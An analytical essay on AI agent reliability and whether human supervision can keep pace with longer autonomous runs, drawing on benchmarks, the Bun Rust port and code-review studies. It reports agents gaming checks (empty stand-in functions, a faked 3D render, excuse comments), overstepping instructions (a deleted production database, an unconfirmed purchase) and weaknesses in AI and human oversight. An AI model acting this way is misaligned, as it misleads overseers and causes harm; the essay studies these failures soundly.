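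Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It rose on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA. This may be the most disappointing result for unattended work. An agent can correctly predict that it will fail 30% of its tasks without being able to predict which ones, in which case a manager can't use its confidence to decide which tasks to check.

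Outcome consistency barely improved on τ-bench and looks much worse on GAIA, but the GAIA comparison is misleading. Each task's score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Haiku failed on GAIA 87% of the time. Even without the comparison, GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 is poor. An agent would get that score if each task had its usual outcome in 89% of runs.

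The comparison is fairer on τ-bench, because accuracies of 20.5% and 79.5% are equally far from 50%, but it covers only 26 tasks. The τ-bench scores are all consistent with three runs of each task, although the protocol specifies five. If each task was run three times, Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. That change is too small to conclude much about progress.

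How the overall score is calculated also makes progress look smaller. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. Robustness was close to its maximum from the start (Haiku had 0.98 on τ-bench), so a third of the score had almost no room to rise, although models still differ a lot on one part of robustness, sensitivity to wording. Predictability accounted for more than four-fifths of the rise from Haiku's 0.70 to GPT-5.5's 0.89. "Small gains in reliability" fairly describes consistency, and discrimination on open-ended tasks, but is misleading about calibration and rule-breaking.

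Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do at work. They gave the agents only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and other software might change the results. A language model judged which rules the agents had broken. Where possible, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's answers, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. The published version corrected the consistency formula, which had given zero to every task with mixed results, and closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers. The Princeton tracker has no models released after mid-2026.

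The paper also answers a more basic objection, that nobody needs to measure reliability separately because a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that today's agents are nowhere near perfect accuracy. They expect agents to keep falling short because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

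The last step is weak for unattended work. Invoices don't get harder to process when researchers write a harder benchmark. If an agent's accuracy on invoices rises from 95% to 99.95%, its owner can probably stop checking them, however inconsistent the agent is on other tasks. For any fixed task, enough capability does eventually fix most kinds of unreliability. But that could take years, as the arithmetic on 99% horizons shows, and until then employers need to know which tasks an agent fails and how badly, because one agent with 80% accuracy might misfile documents while another with the same accuracy deletes them.

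### The cost of a failure and the cost of a check

No single success rate marks the point at which an agent can work alone. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. Whether that is right depends on the task. If checking costs $c$ and would catch every failure, leaving the agent alone is cheaper when

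$$p \times L < c$$

where $p$ is the probability of failure and $L$ is what a failure costs. With a \$20 check, an employer can accept failures up to 4% of the time if each costs \$500, but only 0.04% of the time if each costs \$50,000. The 90% agent is good enough to leave alone if its failures cost less than \$200.

Two incidents in Rabanser and colleagues' paper show how widely the harm from failures can vary. A journalist let OpenAI's Operator agent run errands, and it spent \$31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm the purchase. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite being told not to. If each check cost \$20, paying for checks to prevent failures like the egg purchase would make sense only if they happened nearly two times in three.

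This rule and the hazard models together give a rough idea of when agents could do different kinds of work alone. The next table is for a task that takes a person one hour and costs \$20 to check. The waits again start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | 50% horizon needed, $k = 1$ | Wait | 50% horizon needed, $k = 0.6$ | Wait |
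|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$500 | 4% | 17 hours | under a month | 110 hours | 11 months |
| \$5,000 | 0.4% | 170 hours | 14 months | 5,400 hours | 34 months |
| \$50,000 | 0.04% | 1,700 hours | 27 months | 250,000 hours | 56 months |

The last figure, 250,000 hours, is 125 working years, which is too far to extrapolate the curve reliably. The spread between the rows is more informative. Even under a single assumption about the technology, agents could take over tasks where mistakes are minor years before tasks where mistakes are serious, so partial autonomy probably won't end at one date even within one company.

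The break-even rule doesn't account for failures that reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches only half of the failures, a check is worth half as much, and the acceptable failure rate doubles. The rule must also use the average cost of all failures, which rare disasters can dominate. If 99 failures in 100 cost \$100 each and the other costs \$50,000, the average is about \$600, most of which comes from the single bad case. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide a 1% chance of catastrophic harm.

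An employer also has to find out whether its agent is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 4%, it needs about 75 tasks in a row without a failure. For 0.04%, it needs about 7,500, and someone must check each one. A company with 100 such tasks a day would need two and a half months, and might have to start again if it adopted a new model or tool. METR's set of tasks is far too small for this kind of test. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks just to distinguish his curve from METR's at failure rates around 0.01%. Employers are therefore likely to keep supervising high-stakes work for some time after agents become reliable enough to do it alone, because they won't yet have tested enough tasks to know.

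### Retries, automatic checks and undo

One way employers can make do with a less reliable agent is to let it try again. If it fails 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 99% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 99.9% of the time. But something has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and failed attempts mustn't leave damage behind. Retries also depend on the inconsistency that the Princeton group counts against agents. If an agent can do 90% of tasks but never the other 10%, a hundred attempts at those won't help.

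Automatic checks help more, because they can stop errors from compounding. In the earlier example, the agent had a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right. If a test after every step catches 90% of mistakes and the agent then repeats the step, the chance that an error slips through a step falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The agent then completes the whole task 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same gain as making the agent itself ten times more reliable. Automatic tests are much harder to write for a legal memo or a hiring decision than for software, where programmers already write tests that run in seconds.

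An agent could in principle act as its own check by passing doubtful cases to a person. Even if its confidence percentages are inaccurate, this can work as long as it reliably ranks its successes above its failures. Its owner can then let the most confident half of its work go through and have people check the rest. But Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, which tests customer service tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Customer service is one of the jobs that companies most want to automate, and if agents there can't tell their successes from their failures, people could have to keep checking work that was done correctly.

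Making actions reversible lowers the cost of a failure rather than its probability. If a backup turns a \$50,000 loss into a \$500 one, the acceptable failure rate in the earlier example rises from 0.04% to 4%. Better models would take more than two years to achieve the same gain with $k = 1$, and nearly four with $k = 0.6$. A company can often make actions reversible fairly cheaply by having the agent work on a copy of the data or by holding payments for a day. A person or a test still has to notice the error before the day is up. Some actions, such as sending confidential files to a stranger, can't be held or reversed, so the agent has to meet the stricter failure rate or ask first.

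## Whether today's agents are early versions of fully autonomous ones

The estimates of when agents could work unattended assume that agents will keep improving as they have so far. Those estimates are too early if today's agents lack something that bigger models and more training won't supply.

### Immature or incomplete

One view is that today's agents need to get better at what they already do, rather than gain new kinds of ability. They can already use tools, run for days, keep notes, and start sub-agents, which are copies of the model that take on part of a job. Cotra considers this view possible, writing in Planned Obsolescence that "we may already have all the ingredients in place". She wonders whether tens of thousands of agents, left to write terrible code for years, would eventually advance AI research a little, though she thinks they would more likely get stuck. Greenblatt of Redwood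 Research is more confident. He thinks agents' judgement is poor but improving, and earlier this year he expected that they would soon handle many weeks of fairly well-specified safety research. If this view is right, each new model should need less help than the last, even on vaguely specified work.

The other answer is that today's agents are incomplete. Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate partly because agents forgot what users had taught them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents lack judgement. The team, whose core members include Narayanan, doesn't rule out that better models could acquire judgement, so it only partly endorses this answer. If the answer is right, agents will finish ever larger jobs of the kinds they already do well, but make little progress on other kinds until somebody finds a new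 method.

Neither answer implies a date. Somebody might find a missing ingredient next year, while an immature technology can take decades to mature.

### Very large programming jobs

Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thinks would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure progress. He thinks the agents then did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and missing features. In the other, the result was mostly worse than the best free alternative. He hasn't named the projects, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

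Based on this and similar demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated in March that agents' 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times. He thinks the 90% horizon is much shorter. He had to remind his agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped early. He thinks 15 minutes of advice from a person every day or so would help a lot, because many of their mistakes are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

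Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is a much better documented case. Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many memory-management mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

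Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through the remaining 1,448-file codebase. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests. Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, and they make more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed them all on every platform.

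The work cost about \$165,000 at public prices. He thinks it would have taken three engineers a year, so the agents cost about \$55,000 per engineer-year. He knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. The new version is also in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

But Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and intervened when they went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, they began running commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problems stopped within a few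 hours. On Feng and colleagues' scale, his role was roughly that of a consultant. Without him, the agents might well have wrecked the project on its first day. But anyone could now give agents most of his rules in advance, so these particular failures look like signs of immaturity.

### Research questions with no answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that no program can score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has processed before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 worth of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper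 then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's six-point scale.

They gave one paper a 2, meaning reject, and the other a 1, meaning strong reject.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing setups. People stepped in only for a bug in the agent software and other practical matters. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The same group had earlier watched an agent build and publish an iPhone app.

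The agents' research decisions were much worse. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher would have tried something else. Each finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

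Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used more realistic data, but it also tested its ideas too weakly and produced nothing new. It did spend its whole \$3,000 budget, though, in just over two days and with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The original authors worked for months, and the study doesn't compare the agents with a human researcher given only six days, who might also have written a bad paper. But such a researcher probably wouldn't have stopped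 exploring after five hours, so time pressure is a poor explanation for the agents' worst decisions.

### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost \$200. Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a majority think its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

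When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the rates were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5 because the evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. With 240 projects, the margin of error puts Fable 5's rate between about 12% and 21%, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real.

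A better setup probably accounts for part of the rise since launch. In July the agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work. The budget per project was \$50, or \$150 for Fable 5, up from \$30 at launch.

A low score on these projects is weak evidence of a missing ingredient. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over a profession. Each project comes with a brief and all the files, and none requires agents to remember earlier work or talk to the client, so a lack of those abilities can't explain why agents fail at most of them. At launch, evaluators blamed amateurish quality for 46% of failures and missing pieces for 36%. These look like ordinary weaknesses in design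 and in operating graphical software, which newer models are already reducing.

The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took a person longer, so their failures here don't come from an inability to keep going. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Transcribing music, for example, is quick for a professional but still beyond the agents.

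### Easy to check, or easy to split up

Greenblatt thinks agents do so well on large programming jobs mainly because the results are easy to check. During training, a company can automatically reward a model for correct results. During the job, the agent can run the tests itself, see what failed and try again, so a bad decision wastes time without ruining the result. He thinks the agent's ability to check its own work matters more than the training reward. On tasks that a company can score in training but an agent can't easily check for itself, agents do only a little better than on work that is hard for anyone to check.

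The freelance projects fit this explanation. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%. On one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to make a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D model to catch the fake. Agents are still bad at operating the kind of software this requires, so they also have trouble correcting their own work.

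The research papers fit less well. The AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but their feedback was harder to act on than a failed test in Bun. A failed test points to a specific behaviour in one part of the program, whereas a complaint that a paper contributes nothing new gives the agent no obvious next step. The reviewers also listed the fatal flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers deserved rejection, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

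A rival explanation is that the big programming jobs were easy to split up. Bun's 1,448 files averaged about 370 lines each, and the port already had a design to follow in the original program. The port was closer to thousands of small jobs, which Sumner had put in order, than to one job lasting three person-years. This would explain how agents with a horizon of hours on METR's tasks could finish it. Greenblatt partly agrees, saying that a lot of software consists of many separate chores and that programs built around difficult algorithms are harder to write in small steps.

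Another of his experiments helps separate the two explanations. He gave an agent an AI research task whose result was easy to check, but which required improving something already well optimised. The agent made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' worth on the software projects. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. This is a single task, but it suggests that agents need work they can improve piece by piece as well as check easily.

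Splitting the work doesn't fully explain Bun either. Sumner wanted to divide the new program into about 100 parts, many of which depended on each other in circles. The agents had to work out where code should go across the whole program and then move it. Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, companies can get today's agents to do more alone by writing better tests and dividing the work well, but someone still has to do both.

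### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful with time largely because she remembers what went wrong before. An agent starts each job with what it learned in training. That learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything else the agent needs must fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at once. When a long job fills the window, the agent's software usually replaces older text with a summary, which can lose details.

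*Continual learning* means that a system keeps improving from its own experience. Those who think agents are incomplete say that without it, a person must keep noticing and explaining an agent's mistakes, however capable the agent is at the start.

Those who think agents are immature can reply that written notes may be enough. In the Bun port, for example, the porting guide served as a shared memory for all 64 agents, and adding one rule changed how they all worked within hours. Few companies can retrain their staff that fast. But the agents could apply the lesson only after a person, Sumner, had noticed the problem and written the rule.

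Agents have done worse when they had to find the lessons themselves. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ou and Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI, in which frontier models played a complex board game and could write down what they had learned. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better after 30 attempts. Kirgis and colleagues also gave Fable 5 the full logs of their pilot runs and asked it to rewrite the agents' instructions to prevent the same failures. It drew broad conclusions from a single run and changed rules somewhat arbitrarily, without fixing the main problems.

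Forgetting instructions within one job looks easier to fix. In the research experiments, the agents acknowledged the rules at first but later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used a \$60 review that the team had paid for. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions when their software condensed earlier text. A bug also reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and they lost some context each time. But the bug was specific to that software, and the agent running in Codex had many of the same failings.

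OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, describes an experimental feature that addresses this kind of forgetting. If its notes leave out a requirement or a test result, Astra can look for the missing information in its earlier messages and tool outputs. OpenAI planned to turn the feature on by default within weeks.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that managing memory well can greatly improve an agent's performance. The test puts an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.5% for the best frontier model. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for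 managing context. OpenAI advertises the higher figure, though the lower one is fairer for comparing models. The gap between them is more relevant here because both scores came from the same model.

In about six months, agents went from almost complete failure to a high score on a test of learning, apparently without a wholly new kind of system. This counts against the claim that learning within a task requires a method nobody has yet developed. It is much weaker evidence about learning over months in one workplace, where the lessons are scattered and nobody tells the agent when a new task begins.

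### Telling the two apart

Researchers could test whether today's agents are early versions of fully autonomous ones by giving an agent 30 similar jobs for the same employer and comparing its work on the thirtieth with its work on the first. This would be a better test than scores alone, since a stronger model can start every job at a higher level without learning anything from the last one. If newer models start higher but still don't improve over the 30 jobs, they lack the ability to learn from earlier work. If they do improve, and each new model improves faster, then earlier agents were early versions of autonomous ones.

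People who supervise very large jobs could also count how often they have to step in. If today's agents are early versions of fully autonomous ones, the next port as large as Bun's should need fewer new rules from its supervisor, and the Weibull $k$, which has barely changed across models so far, should start to fall.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the view that today's agents are early versions of fully autonomous ones. In this survey, experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's work on over 6,000 workplace tasks. Most progress was gradual and broad, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If agents lacked some essential ability, we might expect performance to stay flat on tasks that need it while improving on others. But the survey included only text-based tasks that a language model could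 plausibly do, so it probably left out much of the work that depends on months of experience with one employer.

The obvious test of judgement is to repeat the research experiments with better models, as Kirgis and colleagues plan to do on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If agents are immature, their scores should rise towards acceptance without any new method. If they are incomplete, their papers should become better written and better engineered, but they should still commit too early to weak ideas. The pilot runs are slight evidence for the second outcome, because letting the model reason at length before acting greatly improved its literature reviews and writing, but the failures of judgement remained.

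The results may take a long time to interpret, though. Greenblatt suspects that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, which he thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If agents' other abilities double every four months, judgement would take 8 to 12 months to improve as much. One disappointing year would therefore not be enough to tell whether today's agents are early versions of fully autonomous ones. If judgement stagnated for several years while other abilities kept doubling, it would be hard to attribute that to immaturity.

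## Whether human supervision can keep up with longer agent runs

Jarred Sumner could catch his agents' worst habits within hours during the Bun port because he was watching them and knew the original program well. Few employers can spare someone like that for every agent, and the longer agents work between stops, the more there is to watch. If agents' judgement takes years to improve, they will need supervision for years, and it isn't obvious that people can provide it.

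### How people supervise agents now

Some of the best data on supervision comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions, some with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and others with agents that other companies had built on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured each *turn*, which runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

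The median turn has stayed around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. They then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was because the number of users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. By default they must approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

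For agents built by other companies, Anthropic could see only individual *tool calls*, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified nearly a million of them. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

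The 73% is a rough figure. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. But the figure may also miss reviews that a company does later, in software that Anthropic can't see. It also doesn't measure whether the people involved looked carefully. The study covers one company's models, nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and the data ends in early 2026.

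### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust models that could already do more. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

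That last comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. The staff figures are ambiguous too. Opus 4.5 came out during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the model had improved.

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, a 50% time horizon of five hours shrinks to about four minutes at 99% reliability. A user who needs 99% reliability may already be giving the agent all the autonomy it can handle. The steady growth in the longest turns is better evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than users give them, and this is probably true where mistakes do little harm. For that kind of work, autonomy could keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

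### From approving steps to watching for trouble

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps explain why people stop approving every step. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude also wrote 2,400 words in an average turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a person may have several agents running at once. These figures exclude agents that run without a user at the keyboard, which account for a substantial share of use.

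Experienced users therefore let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani calls the most developed form of this "management by exception", in which an orchestrating agent hands out work from a queue and a person gets involved only when something fails. Anthropic regards the change as a better kind of supervision, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

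The rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's interpretation but doesn't prove it. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The data don't show whether experienced users were watching closely or were away during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

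Agents can make supervision easier by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice of approaches. But this works only if an agent detects when it is unsure, which most models in the Princeton group's customer service tests did not do.

A supervisor needs to understand the work to catch trouble. In the June study, Anthropic had Claude judge each user's expertise at the task and look for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests. Claude found such evidence in 15% of sessions with novices and 28–33% of sessions with users of intermediate skill or better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts still succeeded by this measure. Supervision by someone who doesn't understand the task is therefore much less effective, and most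 of the difference comes from basic competence rather than deep mastery.

### Lost skill and attention

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the trouble with supervising automated systems. She wrote about industrial plants where operators had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it. They had to notice when the computer went wrong and then take over, and automation made both tasks harder.

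Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automated process may handle the controls like a beginner. She has to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency can't.

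Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for judging whether a given decision is right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

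Some of this applies less to AI agents. A user can usually pause an agent and spend an hour working out what it has done, whereas a chemical reaction continues while its operators investigate. An agent's supervisor also tends to have too much to look at rather than too little.

The loss of skill is a more serious problem. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Many people who supervise coding agents today likewise learned to program without them. If partial autonomy lasts a decade or more, a growing share of supervisors will never have done the work themselves unless employers pay for practice. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

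Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the paper against building fully autonomous agents, but here they criticise partial autonomy as companies now practise it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. In a study that Passi co-wrote, experienced developers trusted a coding agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an observational study suggesting that endoscopists may lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays.

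None of these studies measured how many harmful actions a tired supervisor lets through. The endoscopists and essay writers weren't supervising agents, and the endoscopy study was observational, so it can't rule out the effect of other changes at the hospitals. The developer study is the most relevant, but the shortcuts it describes aren't necessarily mistakes, because people have to take shortcuts when there is more material than they can read.

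Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which gives the objection some support. But that data covers months of use, and skills may fade over years.

A more speculative worry is that agents will adapt too. Companies often use user approval as a training signal. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make supervision even worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop rather than something researchers have observed.

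They suggest that reviewers check related actions in batches, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's work, as airports insert images of threats into baggage X-rays to test screeners. Bainbridge opposed making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company might avoid this by revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer has responded. But most of these remedies take up supervisors' time, which companies hope to save by using agents.

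### The review bottleneck

Even alert, skilled reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

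| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The company also had more active developers, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had roughly twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were also longer.

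The shares in the table understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and the number without a written human comment rose about fourfold. The number with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, far less than the total. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

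It is hard to tell how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, many defects, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, in which case dropping it made sense under the break-even rule. Or the harm may appear later. The company gave developers unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where AI raised output most, so its reviewers probably faced more extra work than reviewers elsewhere.

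At this company, a shortage of reviewers held agents back only slightly, so it did little to prolong partial autonomy. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, but managers increasingly let work bypass human reviewers, and late in the period they began to approve some changes automatically. Where no law requires a human check, partial autonomy can end because nobody has time to review the work, before anyone has shown that the agent is reliable enough.

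### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers filled most of the gap at that company, and other developers use them too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 39–46% of survey respondents used AI to write review comments with a person in the loop, 13–23% let it write them autonomously, and 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review. Interviews suggested that growth in pull requests leads people to use AI review, rather than AI review leading to more pull requests.

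An AI reviewer can read every line without losing focus, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a reviewer misses 10% of them. If the two err independently, ten mistakes get through, and a second independent reviewer cuts that to one. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that every reviewer shares, all 50 of those get through, along with 10% of the rest, for a total of 55. A second reviewer reduces this only to about 50, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 50.

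An agent and a reviewer are likely to make the same mistakes when they are copies of the same model, since they had the same training. They may also both rely on an ambiguous instruction or an incomplete set of tests, and neither can apply a company rule that nobody wrote down. If the reviewer reads the agent's account of its work instead of checking the work itself, it can repeat the agent's errors.

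The AI judge of freelance work was too generous, and the reviewing agents in the Bun port let workarounds through, which suggests that the problem is real. He and colleagues point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI code reviewers, so nobody knows how large the shared portion is in ordinary work.

Some developers try to reduce the overlap by using models from different companies. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a collection of practitioners' writing, describes a setup in which Anthropic's Claude writes the code and OpenAI's Codex reviews it. This should help with errors specific to one model, but not with a bad instruction or a missing test, because both models work from the same material.

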